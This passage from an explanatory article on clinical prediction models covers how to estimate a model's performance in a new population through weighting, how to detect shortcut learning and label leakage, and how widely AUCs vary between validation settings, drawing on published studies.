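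estimate = [Σ (target patients) h(X) + Σ (distant patients) o(X) × (squared error − h(X))] / n

The first sum is a guess at the errors in the target patients. The second corrects that guess with the errors the model actually made in the distant patients. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because in large samples it is right if either the weights or h(X) is right, though it fails if both are wrong.

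Morrison and colleagues applied this adjustment to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The distant data came from 25,825 current and former smokers who had CT scans in the US National Lung Screening Trial. The target population was all Americans who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 participants in a national health survey. The trial's participants were better educated and less diverse than the survey's. After adjustment, the Brier score was 0.049 (standard error 0.0067), well above the unadjusted figure.

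The survey did not follow anyone up, so nobody can check the estimate of 0.049. Morrison and colleagues tested the correction by dividing the trial's participants into an artificial distant sample and an artificial target sample, and the corrected estimates came close to the truth. But their method of division guaranteed that people with the same characteristics had equal risks in both samples. People who volunteer for a trial may be healthier than other smokers of the same age, education and smoking history, and the survey data can't show whether they are.

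### When risks are not equal

Suppose that in the age example, 20% of the younger target patients have the event, compared with 8.75% in the distant data, because more of them smoke. Neither hospital records smoking, and the weights depend only on age, so the estimated Brier score is still 0.116. The true score is 0.179. The error in calibration is worse, because the weighted outcomes give an O:E ratio of 0.90, which indicates that the model slightly overestimates risk, when the true ratio is 1.39 and the model underestimates it.

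If both hospitals recorded smoking, researchers could include it in the weights even though the model doesn't use it. Steingrimsson and colleagues expect that equal risks will often require adjusting for more variables than anyone would want in a prediction model. But each extra variable divides the patients into smaller groups, which makes it harder to find a similar patient in the distant population for every target patient.

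It is more natural to assume equal risks for prognosis than for diagnosis. In the earlier example of a diagnostic sign, half the patients in the clinic had the disease, but a tenth of those in the general practice did. If the clinic's patients were weighted so that the sign was as common as in the general practice, the estimated number of cases would equal the number the model predicts, and the model's O:E ratio would appear to be 1 instead of 0.28.

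If the two places differ only in how common the disease is, researchers should weight by the outcome. Each clinic patient with the disease then counts as 0.2 of a patient and each one without it as 1.8, which gives the correct O:E ratio of 0.28. To do this, researchers only need to know how common the disease is in the general practice.

Nobody can test the equal-risk condition without outcomes from the target population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), a tutorial on treatment effects, makes the same point about applying trial results to new patients, and recommends checking how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed to different degrees. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) provides a way to do this for prediction models, called an exponential tilt. For a yes-or-no outcome, it means assuming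 that for patients with the same predictors

log-odds in the target = log-odds in the distant population + γ

If γ (gamma) is zero, the risks are equal. γ can't be estimated from the data, but a hospital often knows roughly how many of its patients have the outcome, even if it can't link outcomes to individual records. That rough count is enough to choose a value for γ. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) applies the same idea to combining several studies to estimate a model's sensitivity in a target population.

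In the smoking example, 22% of target patients have the event, but the estimate from the weighted distant data is 14%. A γ of about 0.57 closes that gap and raises the estimated Brier score from 0.116 to 0.164, which removes about three-quarters of the error in that score. The rest remains because γ raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The adjusted risk is 40% for older patients, whose true risk is 27.5%, and 15% for younger patients, whose true risk is 20%. In the general practice, where the only difference was that the disease was rarer, a tilt with a γ of −2.2 would be exactly right.

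### When patients do not overlap

If the distant study had enrolled only older patients, the weighted sum would contain nothing for the 1,400 younger target patients, but n would still count them. The formula would then give a Brier score of 0.06, as if the model had predicted every younger patient's outcome perfectly. Dividing by the total weight instead of n would give 0.20, which is the score for older patients.

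When the overlap is small, the estimate can depend almost entirely on the outcomes of a few patients. If two of the 2,000 distant patients are younger, each gets a weight of 700. The estimate is then 0.067 if neither has the event and 0.347 if one does.

Researchers can detect this problem because they have the predictors for both populations. They can look for very large weights, or for target patients unlike anyone in the distant data. If they find either, they should make the estimate for older patients only.

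### Different patients or a wrong model?

Researchers also use these ideas to try to tell whether a model did badly in new data because the patients were different or because the model was wrong for them.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, start by measuring how much the patients in the development and validation data differ. They fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which dataset a patient belongs to. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable, and the validation mainly tests reproducibility. A higher AUC means the validation tests transportability. They also compare the average and spread of the clinical prediction model's log-odds between the two groups, since a wider spread should raise that model's AUC.

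One example is a model for deep vein thrombosis that uses eight predictors. It was developed on data from 1,295 primary care patients, 22% of whom had a clot, and its AUC in those data was 0.79. The model was then tested in three other groups. Multiplying the predicted odds by the number in the last row of the table makes the predictions right on average.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
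| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Hospital |
| Patients | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of the membership model | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the thrombosis model | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration slope | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Correction to odds | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The patients in group 1 were almost the same as the development patients, and their average predicted risk was nearly identical. Yet a smaller share of them had a clot, and the odds the model predicted were about 70% too high. Group 2 was the easiest to tell apart from the development data, but the model needed almost no correction there. So a membership model helps in deciding what kind of test a validation was, but similar patients can still have different risks. The model underestimated risk in group 3, and Debray and colleagues suspect that it lacked an important predictor.

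A membership model requires patient records from both places, which developers often can't share. Debray and colleagues suggest that the predictors' means and covariances (which measure how the predictors vary together) are enough to approximate one. If the developers never published the covariances, researchers can use those from their own data, although this tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are. At a minimum, developers could publish the mean and standard deviation of the predicted log-odds.

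A hospital can sometimes correct a published result with even less information. Sperrin and colleagues point out that if a validation study reports performance in each subgroup, readers can average those figures, weighted by each subgroup's share of their own population, as in the earlier calculation that combined 0.20 and 0.08 into 0.116. This works for the Brier score, which is an average over patients, but not for the AUC, which compares pairs of patients, many of them from different subgroups. In the age example, the AUC is 0.50 within each age group, because everyone in the group has the same predicted risk, but 0.58 in the whole distant sample.

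### A benchmark for the AUC

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong coefficients. The benchmark for the AUC is the "AUC if the model were right" in the earlier examples of brain injury. Nieboer and colleagues explain how to calculate it:

1. Apply the model to the new patients.
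2. Let a computer decide at random whether each patient has the event, using the predicted risk as the probability.
3. Calculate the AUC for these invented outcomes.
4. Repeat this at least 100 times and take the average.

Case mix explains the difference between the benchmark and the AUC in the development data. If the AUC observed in the new patients differs from the benchmark by more than chance would explain, the coefficients are probably wrong for those patients. Refitting the model in the new data then shows how high its AUC could have been with the same predictors.

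This can reveal a problem that the AUC alone would not. In one of the 14 brain injury studies, the AUC was 0.72, close to the 0.71 in the development data. But the patients were more varied, so a correct model would have reached 0.77 (the benchmark), and the refitted model reached 0.79. In another study, the AUC was 0.85 and the benchmark only 0.73, which suggests that the predictors had stronger effects in those patients than in the model.

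Nieboer and colleagues warned researchers against a permutation test that reduces the whole comparison to one p-value. The test repeatedly shuffles patients between the development and validation data, rebuilds the model each time, and checks whether the original AUC was unusually low. For the study with the AUC of 0.72, the p-value was 0.90, so the test did not flag a problem. In their simulations, it flagged a problem in up to 39% of samples where only the case mix differed, but in 3% or fewer where the coefficients were wrong.

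van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, developed a version of the benchmark for studies in which follow-up ends before some patients have had the event.

The Manchester hospital could also calculate a benchmark for its own patients, because the calculation doesn't require any outcomes. But this benchmark is the AUC that T-MACS would have in Manchester if all its predicted risks were right there, and the hospital is trying to find out whether they are. Weighting the Brisbane outcomes provides at least some evidence about the model's errors.

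### Putting several validations on the same footing

de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, use weights to compare AUCs from different places. They weight the patients in each validation so that their case mix resembles that of one chosen population, such as the development data. In the AUC, each pair of patients then counts in proportion to the product of their two weights. In the age example, this raises the AUC from 0.58 in the distant data to 0.66 for the target's mix of ages. If the AUCs from several places still differ after standardization, case mix probably isn't the reason.

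de Jong and colleagues tried this with eight thrombosis models in 12 sets of data. Standardization reduced the differences between the AUCs, so case mix accounted for some of them. Debray, in *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, gives more detail. The simplest model used only D-dimer, and case mix explained most of the variation in its AUC. It no longer explained the variation in models with two or more predictors, perhaps because each added coefficient is another number that can be wrong in a new place. The average AUC across the 12 sets hardly changed for any of the models.

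The adjusted result depends heavily on the details of the weighting. In simulations, de Jong and colleagues got unbiased results only when the regression behind the weights allowed for curved relationships and the patient populations overlapped. Debray lets the weights depend on the outcome as well as the predictors. If the regression is very flexible, this could make the weighted patients match the development data in every respect, including how the predictors relate to the outcome. The model's AUC would then return to its development value however wrong its coefficients were for the new patients, so it would not reveal the error.

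### Heart valves in five Dutch hospitals

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should decide where doctors will use a model before interpreting its external validation.

If doctors will use the model in the population that supplied the development data, the external data serve only to test it. Researchers should weight the external patients to resemble the development patients and compare the result with internal validation. If the model does much worse in the weighted data than in internal validation, something may be wrong with the model. Researchers should also check how quickly its performance declines as patients become less like those in the development data.

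If doctors will use the model in the external population, the unweighted result is the main answer. Researchers should still divide the patients into those who resemble the development patients and those who don't, to find out where the errors are.

Both scenarios require a measure of similarity, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. It does this well for patients like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so the reconstruction error indicates how unusual a patient is. In simulated data, a logistic membership model sometimes rated patients far from the development data as more similar to it than patients close to it, but the autoencoder didn't. Developers can also send the trained autoencoder to other hospitals without sending patient records.

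Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the approach on patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. Of the 23,418 such patients in a Dutch national registry, they used the 10,693 treated at the five largest hospitals. They left out one hospital at a time and used 80% of the patients from the other four to build a logistic regression model that predicts death within 30 days. They then tested the model on the remaining 20% and on the patients from the hospital they had left out.

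| Hospital left out | Patients | Died within 30 days | Valve inserted through the groin | Worse Brier score than in internal validation? | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | 80% | Yes | Gap smaller or gone |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | 95% | No | – |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | 94% | Yes | Gap smaller or gone |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | 88% | Yes | Gap smaller or gone |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | 56% | Yes | Gap remained |

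Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the models did worse at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 mainly because the patients differed from those in the development data. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar to the development patients, then jumped in the least similar tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues would still use the model tested there in the four hospitals that supplied its development data, as long as software flags very unusual patients and withholds their predictions.

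Azizmalayeri and colleagues then considered using each model in the hospital they had left out. They called a patient dissimilar if the patient's reconstruction error was higher than that of 90% of the development patients. The Brier score was much worse for dissimilar patients in all five hospitals. Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 had many dissimilar patients, so they recommend adapting the model there. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few and could use the model as it is, with the same kind of flag for dissimilar patients.

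This is a sensible way to organise a validation, and the two scenarios help in deciding which result matters. However, the evidence from the five hospitals is weaker than it looks, largely because the Brier score depends on how common the event is. Patients who look unusual to an autoencoder may simply be sicker, which would worsen their Brier score even if their predicted risks were accurate. Withholding their predictions could then deprive doctors of accurate warnings about the patients at highest risk. A calibration plot for the dissimilar patients would help to show whether their predicted risks are accurate.

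The same problem affects the comparisons between hospitals. At Hospital 4, 3.9% of patients died, compared with about 3.1% at the other four. Predicting the local average risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.037 at Hospital 4 and 0.030 at the others, a gap caused by the difference in death rates rather than by model quality.

Hospital 5 is harder to explain. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that 2.7% of its patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, and that weighting raised the figure only to 2.8%. They suggest that patients with the same predictors had a different risk there, which would violate the equal-risk condition. This explanation may be right, but a lower death rate should have improved the Brier score. A model that gave everyone a risk of 3.4% would score about 0.033 at the other hospitals and 0.027 where 2.8% of patients died. Some other fault, such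 as giving low risks to the patients who died, must have outweighed this advantage.

One candidate is the route by which doctors inserted the valve. Hospital 5 used a route other than the groin in 44% of patients, compared with 5% to 20% at the other hospitals. If most hospitals avoid the groin only when a patient's arteries are badly diseased, but Hospital 5 often avoided it out of habit, the same registry entry would describe much sicker patients at those hospitals than at Hospital 5.

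Chance is another possible explanation. Only about 45 patients died at Hospital 5, and the 95% confidence interval for its death rate runs from roughly 1.9% to 3.5%, which includes the other hospitals' 3.4%. Each of the five hospitals had fewer than 100 deaths. The least similar tenth of Hospital 4's patients is about 200 people, of whom about eight would die at the hospital's average rate, so a few extra deaths could have produced much of the jump in that group.

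The weights are also open to question. Steingrimsson and colleagues' formula requires the odds that a patient comes from one population rather than the other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead divide one similarity score by another. A reconstruction error need not be proportional to how rare a kind of patient is, so a score that spots unusual patients well can still produce poor weights.

Finally, all five hospitals are in one small country and record their data using the same detailed dictionary, so differences in recording should be small. This makes the study a good test of whether weighting can correct for differences in patients. Manchester and Brisbane would differ in both patients and recording, and weighting could correct only for the differences in patients.

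### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting only changes how much each distant patient counts. If the Brisbane records contained no troponin values, researchers would have no proper T-MACS predictions to weight. If the Manchester records lacked them, researchers could calculate the model's errors in Brisbane but couldn't weight the Brisbane patients to match Manchester's on troponin, the most informative test for a heart attack.

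When both hospitals record a predictor but measure it differently, weighting can give a wrong result without any visible sign of error. Suppose the distant laboratory's assay reads 10 units too high. Weighting then matches target patients who have a level of 50 with distant patients whose true level is 40. The recorded levels in the two groups are identical after weighting, so the usual check for a good match would not detect the error.

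Adding more distant patients doesn't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as the quality of surgery or a doctor's reasons for ordering a test. With two million distant patients instead of 2,000, the estimate in the smoking example would have a very narrow confidence interval around 0.116, but the true Brier score would still be 0.179. Weighting also can't make a sample of adults represent children, so a hospital that wants to use an adult model in children has to assume that the model's errors follow the same pattern at ages where nobody has tested it.

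Sperrin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their assumptions when they apply a result to another population. The doctors in Manchester would be assuming that patients with the same seven answers have the same risk of a heart attack in both cities. The Brisbane study gives a reason to doubt this, because T-MACS overestimated risk there at every level of predicted risk. If the model was well calibrated in the Manchester patients whose data were used to develop it, then Brisbane patients had a lower actual risk than Manchester patients with the same predicted risk. Weighting the Brisbane patients would include the overestimate in the result for Manchester, whether or not T-MACS overestimates risk there.

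## What can distant data reveal that the target population's own data hide?

Every test on Manchester's own patients uses records that Manchester's doctors, laboratories and machines produced. If a model had learned to rely on some quirk of those records, it would still score well on later patients, because their records would contain the same quirk. Records from Brisbane would probably lack it, so the model's score there would drop. This is the strongest reason to test a model in a distant population where nobody plans to use it. The risk of learning such quirks is much smaller for T-MACS, which has only seven predictors, than for a model that takes in a whole X-ray or medical record.

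### How a model can pass every local test

A learning algorithm fits any pattern that predicts the outcome, whether the pattern comes from the disease or from how the hospital works. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on hospital practices instead of signs of disease.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 500 patients who are too ill to leave the ward, 40% of whom have pneumonia. It uses a fixed machine for 500 other patients, 5% of whom have it. A model that detected only which machine was used, and predicted a 40% risk for the portable machine and 5% for the fixed one, would have an AUC of 0.75 and perfect calibration in these patients. In a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, its AUC would be 0.50.

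A bootstrap can detect overfitting, but it can't detect that a model relies on the link between the machine and pneumonia. That link is real in this hospital, so it recurs in every bootstrap sample and in next year's patients.

Doctors' decisions leave similar traces in the data. An order marked "priority" shows that a doctor was worried, and the hour a blood test was ordered can show this too. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of laboratory tests associated with mortality. For 68% of those tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

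Treatment is an even stronger clue. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* describes a model built on statewide records from Maine to predict who would develop high blood pressure. It had an AUC of 0.87 in 680,810 people from the following year. But *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) points out that five of the model's six most important predictors were common drugs for high blood pressure. The model may largely have been finding people who already had the condition but no recorded diagnosis. Testing it on a later year could not reveal this, because doctors were still prescribing the drugs and leaving some diagnoses out of the records.

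Sometimes the predictors contain the outcome itself, which researchers call leakage. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, using 422,534 admissions to one American hospital. They predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, with an AUC of about 0.97. Staff finalise those codes only after the patient has left or died, and the most informative ones included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Even a code for a scratched cornea was useful, perhaps because doctors record minor injuries when a patient is stable. The researchers also reviewed 92 studies that used this hospital's data to predict events within the same admission, and found that 37 included such codes as predictors.

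Researchers can also create a leak when they assemble the data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, give the example of a sepsis dataset in which records end at the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it and at discharge for everyone else. Patients usually come off a ventilator near discharge, so in these data that event identifies patients without sepsis.

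### Hip fractures in New York

Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to detect fractures on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They tested it on another 5,970, of which 207 showed a fracture, and the AUC was 0.78. Other networks they trained on the same images could predict the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and could often predict whether the X-ray was ordered as a priority (0.79).

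To test whether the fracture model relied on differences between patients or X-ray machines, Badgeley and colleagues compared the X-rays with fractures against different sets of X-rays without them. If both groups came from similar patients and machines, the model could no longer use those differences to tell the groups apart.

| X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
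| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on these and on hospital process variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

The drop to 0.67 may not be a fault, because older and thinner people do break their hips more often, and an X-ray may show that someone is old or thin. The AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is much more concerning. A model that could detect fractures would still find them among similar patients imaged on similar machines, and this one apparently couldn't.

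The model may have been unusually weak. Its training data included only 572 X-rays with a fracture, and shrinking the images to 299 by 299 pixels could have erased fine cracks. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian model trained on more fractures and on higher-resolution close-ups of the hip joint. That model's AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

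The New York test used no distant data, but it required someone to suspect the scanner and the order priority, and to have a record of both for each image. The largest public collections of X-rays lack that information. A distant test can work without anyone suspecting a particular factor, because many local habits differ at once in the distant population, including ones that nobody has noticed.

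### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had shown what a distant test can uncover. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained one model at Mount Sinai, one at the NIH and one on both, and kept Indiana for testing. The table gives the AUCs:

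| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai looked excellent on the combined test data, but within each hospital system it was no better than the model trained only on that system's X-rays. Most of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the source of NIH and Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the corner.

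Indiana's 0.815 showed that 0.931 was too good to be true. Separating the results for the two training systems would have shown it too.

Zech and colleagues then made five training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the share at each hospital system differed. When the share was 5% at both systems, the AUC was 0.739 in new patients from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 in the two systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Across all five sets, the higher the AUC was in the two systems, the lower it was in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise, but one would expect this pattern if the models were learning to recognise the hospital.

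Building a model in a single hospital system doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a neural network correctly classified every portable X-ray as coming from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only later, by looking through the images themselves, that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

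### Shortcut learning since then

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found the same problem in models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models were accurate on images from the sources used in training but inaccurate on images from other sources.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists scanner artefacts and hospital workflows among the causes of fragile models. Some shortcuts are invisible to people, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), so inspecting the images would not always reveal them. Bigger datasets may not help either. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they can preserve the same artefacts, and more capable models may exploit those artefacts more efficiently.

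Researchers have better ways to look for shortcuts without distant data. *RoentMod* describes a tool that edits a chest X-ray to add signs of one disease. When its developers added a disease to normal X-rays, existing models also gave higher probabilities for other diseases, which suggests that those models partly rely on which diseases tend to occur together. *ShortKit-ML* combines more than 20 detection methods in one software package. Its developers recommend using several, because the methods sometimes disagree and a clean result from one is only weak evidence that a model uses no shortcuts.

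### Why a local pattern can be worth keeping

*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) argues that a hospital can have good reason to use a model that fails elsewhere. In its example, hospital A builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well on later patients and helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts it and gets poor results because, unlike hospital A, it has no programme to control antibiotic use.

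Requiring a model to work everywhere can also make it less accurate where doctors use it. In the New York data, a model that combined the image with facts about the patient had an AUC of 0.86, and adding the hospital process variables raised it to 0.91. Lasko and colleagues expect that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could ruin a model, since nearly everything in a medical record depends partly on local practice. They also point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, which is a reason to let a model use the same information.

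Several others take a similar view. *All models are local* (2023) argues that a model whose predictors describe how a hospital delivers care "will not (and perhaps should not!)" work everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, makes an exception for models based on biology alone, which he thinks should work for everyone. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends validating a model on new data from the target population and investigating during development whether it works more widely.

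Local accuracy and accuracy elsewhere don't always conflict, though. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that in intensive care, simple models trained only on local data often beat complex ones trained elsewhere, which supports Futoma and colleagues. But the simpler models also held up better from one hospital to another.

Futoma and colleagues don't think a good local score is enough. They want hospitals to check that a model keeps working over time, to ask whether it is "right for the right reasons", and to know what it relies on. Hospital A should know to update the model if it ended its antibiotic programme.

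### When the pattern breaks

A hospital can't plan for a change it doesn't know matters. Lasko and colleagues describe a model that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. One part of the model turned the scan into a map of the eye's tissues, and a second part made the recommendation from that map. Retraining only the first part on the new scanner's images cut the error rate to 3%, so the second part had not caused the increase.

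A clinic with the original scanner could have used that model safely for years, and all its own tests would have come out well until it bought a different machine. Testing the model on images from a clinic that already had such a machine would have revealed the problem in advance. For this purpose, it would hardly matter whether the two clinics' patients were similar.

A change in workflow can cause the same problem. If the hospital in the pneumonia example began using portable machines for everyone, its model would predict a 40% risk for all 1,000 patients, although only 22.5% of them had pneumonia. Monitoring would detect the error, but only after doctors had begun receiving wrong predictions.

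A distant hospital is an imperfect guide to the target hospital's future. Hospital B's lack of an antibiotic programme matters to hospital A only if A might end its own. The retinal scanner is a more pressing concern because clinics replace their equipment.

### When the score holds but the doctor is misled

Some shortcuts work in every population and still make a model useless or dangerous. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung in one widely used public dataset already had a chest tube, the standard treatment. If no patient without a collapsed lung had a tube, a model that detected only tubes would have an AUC of 0.90. It would miss every patient with a collapsed lung who had just arrived in the emergency department and had no tube yet. Its AUC would be much the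 same in another country if doctors there also took most of these patients' X-rays after inserting the tube. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model which exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

Leakage from codes that staff finalise after discharge is just as hard to catch, because distant records usually contain those codes too. It is also hard to catch in the autism screening models in *Label leakage unmasked*, which use answers to a questionnaire to predict a label that comes from the same questionnaire, because they will score highly on any dataset built that way.

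A prediction can also be accurate but answer a different question from the doctor's. Lasko and colleagues retell the story of a 1997 model of death from pneumonia, in which patients with asthma had a better chance of survival than others. The prediction was accurate because doctors tended to send these patients straight to intensive care. But the researchers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, and keeping someone with asthma at home because of a low predicted risk could be fatal. Data from other hospitals that treated these patients the same way would have confirmed the prediction.

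Doctors may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose 5% of patients who have a hip X-ray have a fracture. A radiologist knows that one patient is frail, has fallen and came with an urgent order, so she estimates the risk at 20%. The model also predicts 20%, entirely from traces of those facts in the image. If the radiologist assumes that the prediction is based only on how the bone looks and combines it with her own estimate, she will arrive at about 54%, although the risk is still 20%.

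Badgeley and colleagues imitated this by combining the image model's predictions with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that analysed everything together and 0.79 for patient data alone. The combination still ranked patients fairly well, but as the example shows, the predicted risks could be badly wrong. Badgeley and colleagues think the shortcut matters much less when a model makes decisions on its own, because no radiologist can then count the same information twice.

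### Following up a poor distant result

A distant test is therefore good at exposing reliance on local habits and bad at exposing habits that hospitals share. The target hospital's own data can help to confirm either:

| What the model may rely on | Likely result in a distant population | Check in the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, ward or hospital | Worse, if different patients use each machine there | Test each machine's patients separately, or match on machine |
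| Order priority or timing of tests | Worse, if doctors there order tests for other reasons | Match on priority and timing |
| Treatment already under way | Often unchanged | Count only predictions made before treatment |
| Information entered after the outcome | Often unchanged | Use only what the record system had stored by the time of the prediction |
| Predictors that define the outcome | Unchanged, if the definition is the same | Compare predictions with an independent diagnosis |

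The check on treatment exposed the weakness of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reported that the model's AUC in Michigan fell below 0.5 when they excluded predictions made after treatment had begun. They used the records of 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's own hospital, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024).

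These checks matter because a poor distant score has many possible causes besides a fault in the model, including a narrower case mix and predictors that don't match. Azizmalayeri and colleagues go further than this evidence allows. They see serious concerns about using a model even in its development population if it does much worse in distant patients weighted to resemble that population. Hospital A's infection model could fail that test at hospital B for a reason that does not affect hospital A's patients. The failure is a good reason to investigate. If the model turns out to depend on the antibiotic programme, hospital A can keep using it for as long as the programme lasts.

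Hussein and colleagues also recommend a silent test on current patients, like the one at Mass General Brigham. This is the best protection against leakage, because codes that staff enter after discharge don't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. The test would not reveal whether the model relies on the scanner, because it uses the same machines.

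## How well do results elsewhere predict performance in the next population?

A hospital considering a model can usually find an AUC or two from other places, and wants to know how far its own AUC is likely to be from those. Researchers can measure this for models that several teams have tested. They use the results from some of the places to predict the result in the next one, then check how close the prediction was.

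van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction*, did this with a registry of cardiovascular models kept at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They used 469 models with 1,603 external validations between them.

### How much the AUC varies from place to place

A published AUC can differ from a model's average for two reasons. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. The other is that the model's true AUC varies from place to place, and more patients don't change that. In symbols,

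observed AUC = average AUC + place effect + sampling error

where the place effect has a standard deviation of τ (tau) and the sampling error has a standard deviation of s.

Estimating a model's τ requires several validations of that model, and 51% of the models had only one. van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore estimated how τ is distributed across all 469 models. The distribution had a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015.

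Suppose a model's τ is 0.05 and researchers have tested it so often that they know its average AUC exactly, at 0.75. The 95% prediction interval, which is the range that should contain the true AUC in 95% of new settings, is

0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.65 to 0.85

More validations can't narrow this range. They narrow the confidence interval, which describes only the average.

With a single validation the range is wider, because the one place tested may itself be unusual. τ then counts twice, once for the old place and once for the new one. If the validation had a standard error of 0.02 and nothing else is known about the average, the margin is

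1.96 × √(0.02² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.14

So an AUC of 0.75 in one hospital is compatible with anything from 0.61 to 0.89 in the next. The validation's own confidence interval would be 0.71 to 0.79, which looks far more reassuring. The same formula shows how much further validations of that size would help:

| Number of validations | Margin for the AUC in a new setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | ± 0.14 |
| 2 | ± 0.12 |
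| 5 | ± 0.11 |
| 10 | ± 0.10 |
| Unlimited | ± 0.10 |

CRUSADE, a model that estimates the risk of major bleeding after one type of heart attack, had an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87) in its first external validation, in Spain. Eight more validations followed, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.81. The pooled average of all nine is 0.69, with a prediction interval from 0.50, which is useless, to 0.89, which is very good.

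van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend combining a model's own results with what is known about other models. The average AUC in the registry is about 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between models. Combining that with the Spanish result, and taking τ as 0.05, gives a best guess of 0.78 for CRUSADE and a range of 0.65 to 0.92 in a new setting. Even this would have been too optimistic, since four of the eight later results fell below 0.65. CRUSADE varies more than most models, with a τ of about 0.09, and nobody could have known that from one test.

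Van Leeuwen and colleagues predicted the AUC in each registry model's next validation from its earlier ones. Intervals based on a τ of 0.055 contained the new AUC nearly 95% of the time. Intervals from the standard method, which sets τ to zero when there is only one validation, missed it far more often.

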